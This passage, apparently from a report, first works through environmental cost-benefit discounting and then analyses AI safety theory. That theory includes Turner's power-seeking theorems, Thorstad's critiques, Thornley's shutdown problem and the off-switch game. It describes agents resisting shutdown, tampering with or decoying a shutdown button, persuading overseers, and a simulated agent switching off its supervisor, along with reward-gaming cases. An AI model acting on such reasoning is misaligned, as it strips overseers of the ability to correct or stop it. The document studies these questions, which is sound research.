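This is the formula for an income that lasts forever, with the discount rate adjusted for the trends, so the planner in effect discounts the dam's income at r + k and the loss of the valley at r − g. Gudding and Skonhoft report that Fisher and Krutilla preferred this method to choosing a lower discount rate for environmental benefits, because the planner has to state how fast they expect each value to change.

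The table uses D = 20, P = 4, C = 100 and k = g = 2%. In the last column, both yearly values stay constant.

| Discount rate | Dam's income | Loss of the valley | Net present value | Net present value with constant yearly values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 400 | 400 | −100 | 433 |
| 4% | 333 | 200 | 33 | 300 |
| 5% | 286 | 133 | 52 | 220 |
| 8% | 200 | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| 12% | 143 | 40 | 3 | 33 |
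| 15% | 118 | 31 | −13 | 7 |
| 20% | 91 | 22 | −31 | −20 |

With constant values, the dam earns 16 a year more than the valley forever, so it becomes more attractive as the discount rate falls and is worth building at any rate below 16%. If the values change over time, the dam has a positive net present value only at rates between about 3.5% and 12.5%, with the highest value at about 5.2%.

A very patient planner rejects the dam because of its losses in the distant future. For the first 40 years, the dam's annual income exceeds the annual value of the preserved valley. After that the valley would be worth more, and the gap keeps growing. After a century, the dam brings in 2.7 a year, while the valley would have been worth 30. At a discount rate of 3%, the later losses cancel out the earlier gains, leaving nothing to cover the cost of building. At 2% or less, the present value of the lost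 valley is infinite, and the planner should refuse any dam of this kind, however little the valley is worth today.

A very impatient planner rejects the dam because it costs 100 now and pays back slowly. At a discount rate of 20%, the dam's future income is worth only 91, so it would fail even if the valley were worthless. Between 12.5% and 18%, the dam would cover its own cost but not the loss of the valley as well. The impatient planner preserves the valley mainly because the dam is expensive, and would accept a cheaper dam that did the same damage. If the dam cost 50, it would pass at any rate between about 3.2% and 29%, but planners at 3% would still refuse it.

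The dam passes at a narrower range of discount rates when the valley is more valuable. In the example, if the valley is worth more than about 6.1 in the first year, the dam fails at every rate. The range also depends on how the values of the dam and the valley change over time. Gudding and Skonhoft point out that a power project may become more valuable as electricity becomes more expensive. If the project's value starts out higher than the valley's and rises faster, a lower discount rate always favours building.

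Porter's formula assumes that the planner knows how fast the valley's value will grow. Suppose the growth rate is equally likely to be 0% or 4%. At a 5% discount rate, the expected loss from flooding the valley is 240, the average of 80 and 400, compared with 133 if growth is certain to be 2%. The dam's net present value falls from 52 to −54. If the planner will know the growth rate in ten years, waiting is worth 16, because the dam would still be worth building then if the valley's value has not grown. At 8%, the dam is worth 25 now and waiting is worth only 3, so the planner should build. Here a lower rate favours waiting both because the distant loss counts for more and because the planner will learn how large it is.

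### Damage that outlasts the project

Most projects wear out, but some of the damage they do is permanent. Gudding and Skonhoft showed that this difference alone can produce two cut-off discount rates, even if neither the project nor the land changes in value from year to year. At a very low rate, the permanent loss outweighs any profit from a project that eventually ends.

Their example is a wind farm of 68 turbines on the Norwegian island of Smøla, which cost about 1 billion kroner and was expected to earn about 133 million a year for most of a 24-year life. The turbines can be taken down, but the roads and foundations may leave permanent marks, and collisions with the blades killed 13 white-tailed eagles between 2005 and 2007. If the permanent damage amounts to 0.03 kroner for each kilowatt-hour of yearly output, the farm is worth building at discount rates between about 1% and 8%. If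 the owner replaced the turbines every time they wore out, there would be at most one cut-off rate instead of two, because the profits would last as long as the damage.

At the 8% rate that the Norwegian energy regulator used, the wind farm could be justified with permanent damage of up to 0.027 kroner per kilowatt-hour. The regulator estimated the environmental cost at 0.004 to 0.02 kroner, which is below that limit, but a survey of what Norwegians would pay to avoid the harm from wind power put it above the limit, at 0.03 to 0.11 kroner.

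## An artificial agent choosing between more and fewer future states

A government that leaves a valley alone can still choose between damming it and preserving it. Some AI researchers expect artificial agents to keep their choices open too, whatever their goals, and worry that agents will avoid shutdown for this reason. Steve Omohundro conjectured in 2008 that AI systems with goals would tend to acquire power, because power helps with almost any goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. For example, someone who has to reach a random point on Earth as fast as possible will probably start by driving to the nearest airport, wherever the point is. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador doubted in 2019 that the idea applies to machines, arguing that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct that would make it want to dominate others.

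Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and his co-authors turned this dispute into a mathematical question. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a result about extremely patient agents. The published version, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), makes weaker assumptions about the agent's goals, and some of its results hold at every discount factor.

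### A world with eight states

Their model is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the next state after each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In Pac-Man, the state is whatever is on the screen. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on receives a total of

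R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ is the discount factor. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy makes this total as large as possible.

The main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go to a left room, a right room or a shutdown state. Shutdown is terminal, so the agent can never leave it, and it cannot return to the start from either room. Each room has an entrance, an upper corner and a lower corner, and the agent must go from the entrance to one of the corners. In the right room it can stay in either corner or move between them. In the left room it can stay in the lower corner, but from the upper corner it must move to the lower one on the next step.

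The right room therefore has a match for every path in the left room, and also lets the agent settle in the upper corner. Turner and colleagues describe each path by how much each state on it counts towards the total. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 goes right and settles in the upper corner, the start counts for 1, the entrance for 0.9 and the corner for 8.1.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals in general. To measure the power that a state gives an agent, they consider many reward functions, calculate how well an optimal agent would do with each, and average the results:

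POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the discounted total reward that an optimal agent collects from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward in s itself, because the agent is already there and can't change it. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ converts the discounted total into a reward per step. For example, a steady reward of x starting at the next step is worth γx/(1 − γ), which the multiplication turns back into x.

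Suppose every state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent in the shutdown state collects the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so POWER there is 1/2. In the right room, the agent can choose the better of two corners and stay in it. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so POWER in the right room is 2/3. Neither value depends on the discount factor.

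In the left room, let a be the reward in the lower corner and b the reward in the upper one. If a is larger, the agent stays in the lower corner and gets a at every step. If b is larger, it does best to go to the upper corner first and then alternate, which gives it (b + γa)/(1 + γ) per step. That is (b − a)/(1 + γ) more than staying in the lower corner. On average, the upper corner's advantage, counted as zero when it has none, is 1/6, so

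POWER(left room) = 1/2 + 1/(6(1 + γ))

This number falls from 2/3 towards 0.58 as γ rises, because an impatient agent cares mostly about the next step, when it can be in whichever corner it prefers, while a patient agent also counts the steps it must spend in the other corner.

The table gives these values and the extra discounted total the average agent can collect in each room compared with shutdown. These differences are new calculations from the definition.

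| Discount factor | Discount rate | POWER, shutdown | POWER, left room | POWER, right room | Left room's extra value | Right room's extra value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 8.3 | 16.5 |

The right room's extra value is γ/(6(1 − γ)), which is the multiplier γ/(1 − γ) from the job seeker's rule times the gain of 1/6 per step from having a second corner to choose from. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would therefore give up about a hundred times as much to enter the right room as one with a discount factor of 0.5, although the difference in POWER is the same. As the discount factor rises, even the left room becomes more valuable relative to shutdown, while its POWER falls.

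These figures are averages over agents that each know their own rewards, and some of those agents prefer shutdown to any other state. Suppose an agent gets 0.9 per step in shutdown and at most 0.6 in the right room. From the second step on, shutdown gives it 0.3 more per step. That difference is worth 2.7 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 29.7 at 0.99, so patience makes this agent more willing to shut down.

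### When POWER depends on patience

POWER does rise with patience if the agent has to wait before it can use its options. Turner and colleagues showed that if an agent must first walk down a corridor of ℓ steps with no choices, then

POWER(start of corridor) = (1 − γ^ℓ) × average reward + γ^ℓ × POWER(end of corridor)

When a three-step corridor leads to the right room, POWER at the start of the corridor rises from 0.52 at a discount factor of 0.5 to 0.62 at 0.9 and 0.66 at 0.99.

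Patience can also affect which of two states has more POWER. In an example from the 2019 paper, one state gives the agent an immediate choice between two places to settle, and the other gives it a choice among three places after a step of waiting. POWER is 2/3 in the first state and 1/2 + γ/4 in the second, so the second state has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3. Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* compares this to a deal between two roommates, in which one gains short-term power by picking today's ice cream shop and the other gains long-term power by picking where they will live next year.

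### Counting reward functions

Few people would expect an AI system's rewards to be independent random numbers, and in the 2021 paper Turner and colleagues replaced that assumption with a method of counting. They start with any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. They then count the versions in which going right is an optimal first move and going left isn't, and those in which the reverse is true. Going right is optimal for "most" reward functions if the first count is at least as large as the second for every starting reward function. The same definition covers probability distributions over rewards.

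"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech because it allows a tie. If one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, there are eight shuffled versions. Going right is optimal in the three where the reward is in the right room, going left in the three where it is in the left room, and shutting down in one. In the eighth, the reward is at the start and all the actions are equally good.

Going right is better in at least as many shuffled versions as going left. The proof works by swapping the rewards of the two rooms, entrance for entrance and corner for corner. If going left was better before the swap, going right is better after it, because the right room has a matching path for every path in the left room. Every shuffled version that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right.

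But some versions that favour right have partners that also favour right. Suppose the upper right corner has a reward of 1, the lower left corner has 0.7 and every other state has 0. The agent should go right. After the swap, the 1 is in the upper left corner, where the agent can't stay, and the 0.7 is in the lower right corner, where it can. At any discount factor above about 0.43, the agent should still go right.

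The swap works the same way for patient and impatient agents, so the result holds at every discount factor. But it requires a precise symmetry, which Turner and colleagues say is hard to satisfy. One extra step on the way into the right room would break the symmetry, because the agent would then take longer to reach the right corners than the left ones.

### Why shutdown needs a different argument

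The symmetry fails for the choice that matters most for safety, which is between shutdown and either of the rooms. An agent that chooses shutdown reaches its final state in one step, but an agent that goes right has to pass through the entrance first, so no path to the right room matches the path into shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies the theorem that covers every discount factor to shutdown in this example, but shutdown doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

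A new count shows that the conclusion can also fail. If two of the eight states have a reward of 0 and the other six have a reward of 1, there are 28 possible cases. At every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal and going right is not in seven of these cases, while going right is optimal and shutdown is not in six. In six of the seven cases that favor shutdown, the entrance to the right room has a reward of 0, so the agent loses one unit of reward on the way in. It can't make up for this loss later, however patient it is, so shutdown is better. Shutdown does lose to the two rooms taken together, since it is the only optimal choice in two of the 28 cases and is worse than one of the rooms in seven.

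Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by studying agents that maximise their average reward per step over an infinite future, which corresponds to γ = 1. States that such an agent passes through only once don't affect this average, so only where it ends up matters. In the count above, going right then beats shutdown in seven cases and loses in one.

From the start, the agent can end up staying in shutdown, the lower left corner or either right corner. It can also alternate between the two corners of either room, although alternating in the right room is never better than staying in the better corner. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, agents that maximise average reward end up in the larger of two sets of such outcomes if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. So, for any given state, most reward functions don't lead these agents to settle there if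 they could settle in other states.

An agent can't leave a terminal state, so an agent that settles elsewhere must never enter one, whereas a robot can cross the middle of a room without settling there. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-reward agents tend to avoid shutdown, just as they tend to avoid dying in Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive has thousands of other possible outcomes.

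In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent gets a reward of 3 in shutdown, 2 in each left corner, 1 in each right corner and 0 elsewhere, so it should shut down. There are 1,680 ways to arrange these rewards among the eight states. By a new count, an agent that maximises its average reward should avoid shutdown in 1,210 of them, or 72%.

### What happens when γ is close to 1

Turner and colleagues show that if an action leads to more POWER at γ = 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1, because POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1. One might expect their γ = 1 results about which action is optimal to extend in the same way, but they leave that question to future work.

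How close to 1 the discount factor γ must be depends on the reward function. Suppose that shutdown gives a reward of 0.99 per step, the best right corner gives 1 and the entrance gives 0. The agent should go right only if γ is above 0.99. If shutdown gives 0.999, γ must be above 0.999, so no single value works for every agent. But David Blackwell showed in 1962 that for any one reward function, the optimal policy eventually stops changing as γ rises. Turner and colleagues added that the ranking of any two paths can change at most 2n − 2 times in a world with n states, or 14 times in this example.

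The table lists what Turner and colleagues prove for each range of discount factors.

| Result | Condition on the environment | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| A state with more future paths has more POWER, for most rewards | Its paths include a copy of the other state's paths | Any |
| The action that keeps more paths open is optimal, for most rewards | Its paths include a copy of the other action's paths, and the agent can't reach either set in another way | Any |
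| Agents end up in the larger set of long-run outcomes, for most rewards | The larger set includes a copy of the smaller one | Average reward (γ = 1) |
| Agents avoid a terminal state, for most rewards | The agent can settle in other states | Average reward (γ = 1) |
| An action that leads to more POWER at γ = 1 also does so below 1 | None beyond the difference in POWER at γ = 1 | Close enough to 1 |
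| Each set of final states is optimal for a share of agents equal to its share of all final states | Rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, and every path ends in a single state | Limit as γ approaches 1 |

The last row is the 2019 theorem, which does apply to what patient agents do. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with a grid from a well-known AI textbook, in which the agent can settle in any of eleven states. The agent can never leave one of these states, which can represent shutdown. Avoiding that state is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent under ten elevenths of reward functions. The same fraction holds if the agent will be forced into that state unless it first takes steps to prevent this, however complicated, because the loss from any fixed delay becomes negligible as γ approaches 1. Elliott Thornley's theorem about agents that can influence their own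 shutdown button starts from different assumptions.

The 2019 theorem does not cover the left room, because an agent there may want to alternate between corners. By direct calculation with uniform rewards, as the discount factor γ approaches 1, going right is optimal for 47% of agents, going left for 29% and shutting down for 24%. If the agent can only choose between the right room and shutdown, the probability that going right is better is 1/2 + γ/6, which is 58% at γ = 0.5, 65% at 0.9 and 66.5% at 0.99. Patience therefore affects the share of agents that avoid shutdown much less than it affects the average value of avoiding it.

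An action can lead to more POWER without being the better choice for most agents. In an example from Turner and colleagues, with uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. Yet going north-east is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The agent could reach the same final states by going north, but for most reward functions this would be a detour.

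POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Suppose that one door leads to a choice between two final states. A second door leads to three, but two of these each require one specific action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, POWER is 2/3 behind the first door and 3/4 behind the second. An agent that will never find those two actions can expect only 1/2 behind the second door, so in practice the first door gives it more power. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest an adjusted measure based on the policies that an agent can actually find.

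### Does the count predict what AI systems will do?

Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts the theorems but argues that they do little to support fears that AI will disempower humanity. He thinks those fears require many intelligent agents to pursue something so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Showing that power would be useful to them isn't enough. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

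Thorstad's first objection is that Turner and colleagues change the subject, which he calls premise shifting. If agents resist shutdown, it will be harder to stop one that is trying to disempower humanity, but this doesn't show that any agent will try. To connect the two claims, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad replies that an agent may like to keep its options open without being willing to cause a catastrophe to do so. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that removing humans might even close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. POWER is also only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

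A defender of the theorems can answer that resistance to shutdown matters even if the agent never tries to take over, because developers who discover that a system has a slightly wrong goal need to be able to turn it off and fix it. Turner and colleagues make this point, and they also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. The argument is a good defence of the theorems as a reason to worry about losing the ability to correct AI systems, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's point about catastrophe, for which the paper offers only the conjecture.

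Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its paths include copies of all the paths in both rooms, so going to Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions at every discount factor. With ten states in which the agent could stay, Dreamland would have a POWER of 10/11 under uniform rewards, compared with 2/3 in the right room. Thorstad says that defenders can accept that agents would go there, which would give developers an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all of Dreamland's states are much the same, but then the number of states no longer shows that the agent would avoid shutdown either.

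The best reply is to accept part of the second option and count the outcomes that a goal could plausibly distinguish, rather than the states a modeller draws. Few goals would depend on the exact sheep count, but many would depend on whether the agent has built something. By that standard, continuing to operate offers more outcomes than either shutdown or Dreamland. However, this reply depends on an assumption about which goals are plausible, whereas the theorems were meant to work without one.

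Developers have no reason to keep an agent that goes straight to Dreamland or shuts itself down when it should be working. They would change its training until it did its job, and the resulting agent would prefer other outcomes. This is a reason to expect deployed agents to avoid shutdown while they have work to do, but it depends on what developers select for, not on the theorems. Developers could also select for agents that allow shutdown when asked.

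Thorstad's third objection is that shuffled rewards are no evidence of what a given agent will do, because an agent acts on its own values. In his example, he values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding more crimes would increase the number of shuffled versions in which he commits one, without making him any more likely to do so. Similarly, if training reliably produces an agent that prefers shutdown, the agent doesn't have that preference by luck.

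Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that some shuffled versions of a reward function may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), extends the argument beyond optimal behaviour. It shows that many ways of making decisions tend to lead to power-seeking if someone can point them at a different target by changing a setting.

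The disagreement is then about how easily training could have given a system different values. Thorstad mentions cases in which training went wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. He considers these systems too simple to be much evidence about advanced ones, and notes that GPT-4o, when he asked, refused to give every human tumours to speed up cancer research. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act while pursuing a goal, and the tomato and key examples do not show how often an advanced system would resist shutdown. The count is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about how an agent got its goals, but it should carry less weight as evidence about the agent's training and behaviour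 accumulates.

### Turner's doubts about his own work

Turner came to doubt the theorems' relevance for a different reason. In May 2023 he added a note to his blog post calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). He said the post gave a very unrealistic picture of the role of rewards in reinforcement learning. In 2024, he wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on the theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward.

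The theorems describe policies that are optimal for a given reward function. In training, an algorithm uses rewards to adjust the system, making it more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour. The resulting system may do well on its training tasks without trying to maximise reward, and its behaviour is rarely optimal. Avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions, but this doesn't show that most of them would train a system to avoid shutdown.

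None of this makes the proofs wrong. A system that actually planned towards a goal would fit the model, with its goal in place of the reward function, however it acquired that goal. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such systems.

Turner's doubt also applies to the discount factor. In reinforcement learning, γ is usually a setting that engineers choose for the training algorithm, where it determines how much credit an action gets for later rewards. Whether γ was low or close to 1, the trained system does not necessarily discount the future at that rate when it makes its own plans. If developers wanted to make an agent impatient so that it had less interest in staying switched on, they would have to check how far ahead the trained system plans.

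## An agent that can act on its own shutdown button

In the eight-state world, shutdown was a state the agent could choose to enter. In practice, the people running an AI system would decide when to turn it off, and the system could only try to influence the outcome, for example by disabling the switch or talking them out of using it. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) analyses an agent in this position. The problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley describes the agent by the preferences it acts on after training, not by the reward function that trained it, so Turner's objection about the role of rewards does not apply directly. He does assume that these preferences are orderly.

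### Leave, prevent or cause

At one moment the agent has three actions. It can leave the button alone, in which case it expects someone to press it with some probability, say 50%. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers that probability, or try to cause the press, which raises it.

Thornley's first result assumes six conditions. The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available. Its preferences do not run in a circle. It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better. Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to it. It thinks at least one step ahead. It is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tampered with the button. An agent that meets these conditions and prefers to stay on will always try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be off will always try to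 get it pressed. Patience does not matter here, because the agent loses nothing by tampering, so even a slight preference settles the choice.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but Thornley shows that it would be hard to make such an agent useful. He adds a condition called completeness: given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find from 0 to 5 in either a short life or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. If a short life with 3 facts is exactly as good as a long life with 2, it must be better than a long life with 1 and worse than a long life with 3. Each short life can therefore equal at most one long life, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one.

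### What a patient agent will give up

In practice, tampering uses time and energy that the agent could spend on its goal. Thornley's third theorem shows why the agent may tamper anyway. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, are not circular, and don't depend on what else is available. It also assumes that only the agent's success at each step and the time of shutdown matter to the agent.

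Thornley defines patience without a discount factor, as a willingness to accept less now for more later. Take an agent that expects to find 10 facts today and 10 tomorrow. It would give up 5 of today's facts for 10 more tomorrow, so it prefers (5, 20) to (10, 10). It would not take 5 more today at the cost of 10 tomorrow, so it prefers (10, 10) to (15, 0). Now compare (10, 10) with a life in which it finds 10 facts today and someone then shuts it down. By completeness, there are three possibilities:

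- The agent prefers (10, 10) to the life that ends in shutdown. Since it prefers (5, 20) to (10, 10), it must also prefer (5, 20) to shutdown, so it would sacrifice 5 facts today to avoid shutdown and find 20 tomorrow.
- The agent prefers shutdown to (10, 10). It must then also prefer shutdown to (15, 0), so it would sacrifice 5 facts today to bring shutdown about.
- The agent finds the two equally good. Both of these conclusions then follow.

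The same steps work for any trade that the agent is patient enough to accept. With ordinary discounting, it will give up a fact today for k facts tomorrow if k is more than 1/γ = 1 + r. To gain 100 facts tomorrow, it would give up almost 50 today at a discount factor of 0.5, 90 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Thornley therefore concludes that more patient agents will sacrifice more earlier to influence the button later. In his example, an agent that prefers 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today will give up all 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. He considers this much patience a low standard for a useful agent, and at a constant discount rate it requires only a γ above 0.495.

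These trades concern a single later step, but an agent that avoids shutdown may run for much longer. Suppose that giving up some reward now lowers the chance of shutdown at the next step by 50 percentage points, and that every later step is worth 1 if the agent is on and nothing if it is off. The agent will sacrifice up to half of γ/(1 − γ), the multiplier from the job seeker's rule.

| Discount factor | Value of all later steps | Most the agent will pay | Weight on a payoff 20 steps ahead |
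|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 49.5 | 0.82 |

If every later step were worth −1, the agent would give up the same amounts to be shut down. A more patient agent would give up more to get the outcome it already prefers, whether that is staying on or being shut down.

A simulated agent can face the same calculation. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a 2026 paper, an agent called the child can switch off its supervisor, the mother. This takes one step, after which the child receives its own reward r at every step, worth γr/(1 − γ). To prevent this, the reward for serving her requests must be at least 82% of r in the child's training world, and under the formula this percentage is higher for a more patient child. In some simulations, the child often switched her off.

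### Is the agent buying an option?

The agent gives up reward now so that it can still act later, much as an investor pays for a call option. But most of what it gains in the table is ordinary reward, because each later step is worth 1 whatever the agent learns. To add a real choice, suppose that an agent still on at the next step will find out whether a second task is worth 2 per step or nothing, which are equally likely, and can then choose between that task and the usual one. A later step is now worth 1.5 on average, and at γ = 0.9 the agent will give up as much as 6.75 instead of 4.5. Only the extra 2.25 comes from the freedom to choose. The other 4.5 does not depend on learning anything, and neither did the case for preserving Hells Canyon.

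Tampering can also be an irreversible investment that is worth postponing. Suppose an agent can prevent a shutdown two steps from now by giving up 3 units of reward, either now or at the next step. At the next step, it will know whether anyone intends to press the button. If there is a one-half chance that someone does, waiting reduces the expected discounted loss from 3 to 1.35 at γ = 0.9. The agent should wait as long as it is sure it will still be able to prevent the shutdown. Thornley's theorem shows how much an agent would be willing to give up, but an agent that leaves the button alone early on may only be waiting to see whether it needs to act.

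### Making agents impatient or averse to tampering

Thornley considers training agents to be impatient, for example by giving them less reward for facts they discover later. He thinks this is promising but that any increase in impatience makes agents less useful. The last column of the table shows how much. For a task that takes an effort of 1 now and is rewarded in 20 steps to be worth doing, the reward must be about 1.2 at γ = 0.99, 8.2 at 0.9, and more than a million at 0.5. Thornley says the main question is whether people can keep tampering difficult enough that it isn't worthwhile for an agent patient enough to be useful.

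The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a step. An agent that acts once a second with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a payoff one minute away a weight of only 0.55, and a payoff an hour away almost none. A factor close to 1 may therefore still be far too low for a task that takes a day.

Another approach is to train the agent to dislike tampering, which would violate the last of the six conditions. Thornley doubts that developers could tell whether the dislike was general enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy button, persuade people not to press the real one, or enlist other agents to block it. The dislike might also be too weak. If it lowers the value of tampering by 5, the agent in the table won't tamper at γ = 0.9 but will at γ = 0.99.

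### Leaving a human the veto

Thornley's agent may be quite sure of what it wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that wants whatever a particular person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out an act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the person decide. The person knows whether the act would be good for her, and switches the robot off if it would be bad.

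Under these assumptions, proposing the act is never worse for the robot, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The robot's gain from proposing is the waiting premium: the value of letting her decide minus the value of acting now or switching off, whichever is higher. If the act looks good on average, the gain equals the expected loss that her veto prevents. A larger possible benefit does not change this gain, as in Bernanke's bad news principle.

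The game has no discounting, but it is easy to add. Suppose an act is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1, and the person takes one step to decide. Acting now is worth 0.5 on average. If the agent defers, she allows the act only when it is worth 2, so deferring is worth γ × ½ × 2 = γ. The agent defers only if γ is above 0.5, so patience protects human control here. The planner in the first valley example made the same kind of comparison and waited when γ was above two thirds.

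How patient the agent must be depends on how confident it is. In the hotel examples in this table, an assistant called Rob considers booking a room for Alice. The examples come from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), which takes the first one from Stuart Russell. The discount factors were calculated for this report.

| Possible worth of the act | Acting now | Human decides at once | Discount factor above which the agent defers |
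|---|---|---|---|
| +2 or −1, equally likely | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Hotel, anywhere from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 0.56 |
| +20 or −1, equally likely | 9.5 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Hotel, anywhere from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.988 |

Without discounting, Rob defers even when he is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel. But he gains so little from deferring that a discount rate of about 1.25% per step cancels the gain. How quickly the human answers therefore matters as much as how patient the agent is. If Rob discounts by 1% a second and Alice takes a minute to reply, he will book the first hotel without asking.

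### When deferring is a mistake

People also make bad decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They find that the robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the human's decisions become less reliable. In the example of +2 and −1, suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with a fixed probability. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 defers if that probability is below about 33%, and one with a factor of 0.6 defers only if it is below about 11%.

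Developers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want will not know what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, find out by itself what the person wants and then decide. A patient robot would discount the delayed payoff less, so patience does not protect the switch in this case.

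The incentive to defer also fades as the robot learns, because a robot that has received many answers gains little from one more. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a version in which the human sends a message about her preferences. If her decisions are imperfect, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is still uncertain. That paper, like the original, leaves games with many rounds, where patience would matter most, to future work.

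Neth accepts the mathematics but questions two of its assumptions. One is that the robot values learning. The usual justification is a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because the evidence might mislead it. So may an agent that does not assign exact probabilities. Neth adds that correct updating is too hard to compute in general, and that a sophisticated agent would know it might fail. If there is any chance of failure, however small, there is some situation in which the agent should refuse free information. Good's theorem also may not apply to an agent that discounts the future, since information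 that takes time to arrive is not free.

The other assumption is that the robot learns what the human actually prefers. If Rob sometimes mishears Alice's yes as no, and her no as yes, deferring to her may be worse than booking. For the hotel worth −10 to 90, by a new calculation, a 1.3% chance of mishearing her is enough, even with no discounting. Impatience or a poor connection will therefore most easily lead confident agents to act alone. Deference is not guaranteed, but these objections don't establish how often it would fail, and an agent with real doubts about what people want would still defer in most of the examples here.

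### Does a shutdown request change the agent's mind?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) uses the off-switch game to argue against Thornley. In Thornley's set-up, the agent compares being on with being off before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down once someone asks.

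Thorstad gives two reasons why a shutdown request could change the agent's preferences. The request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that cares about human wishes will not regard obeying and disobeying it as equally good. Only the second reason conflicts with Thornley's condition that the agent does not mind tampering. The first reverses the effect of patience. Suppose a request leads the agent to put a 10% chance on each later step being worth −20 instead of 1. The expected value of each later step is then −1.1, so a more patient agent will do more to make sure it stops.

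This only works if the agent cares about the harm and believes the person who warns it. Thorstad argues that anyone who fears a catastrophe has to show that agents wouldn't care about such harm, and that failing to do everything people want is much less serious than ignoring an emphatic warning of disaster. His criticism is most convincing for catastrophes, which are his subject. If developers want to replace a system that works fairly well with a better one, the system learns little about harm from their request, and Thornley's argument remains mostly convincing.

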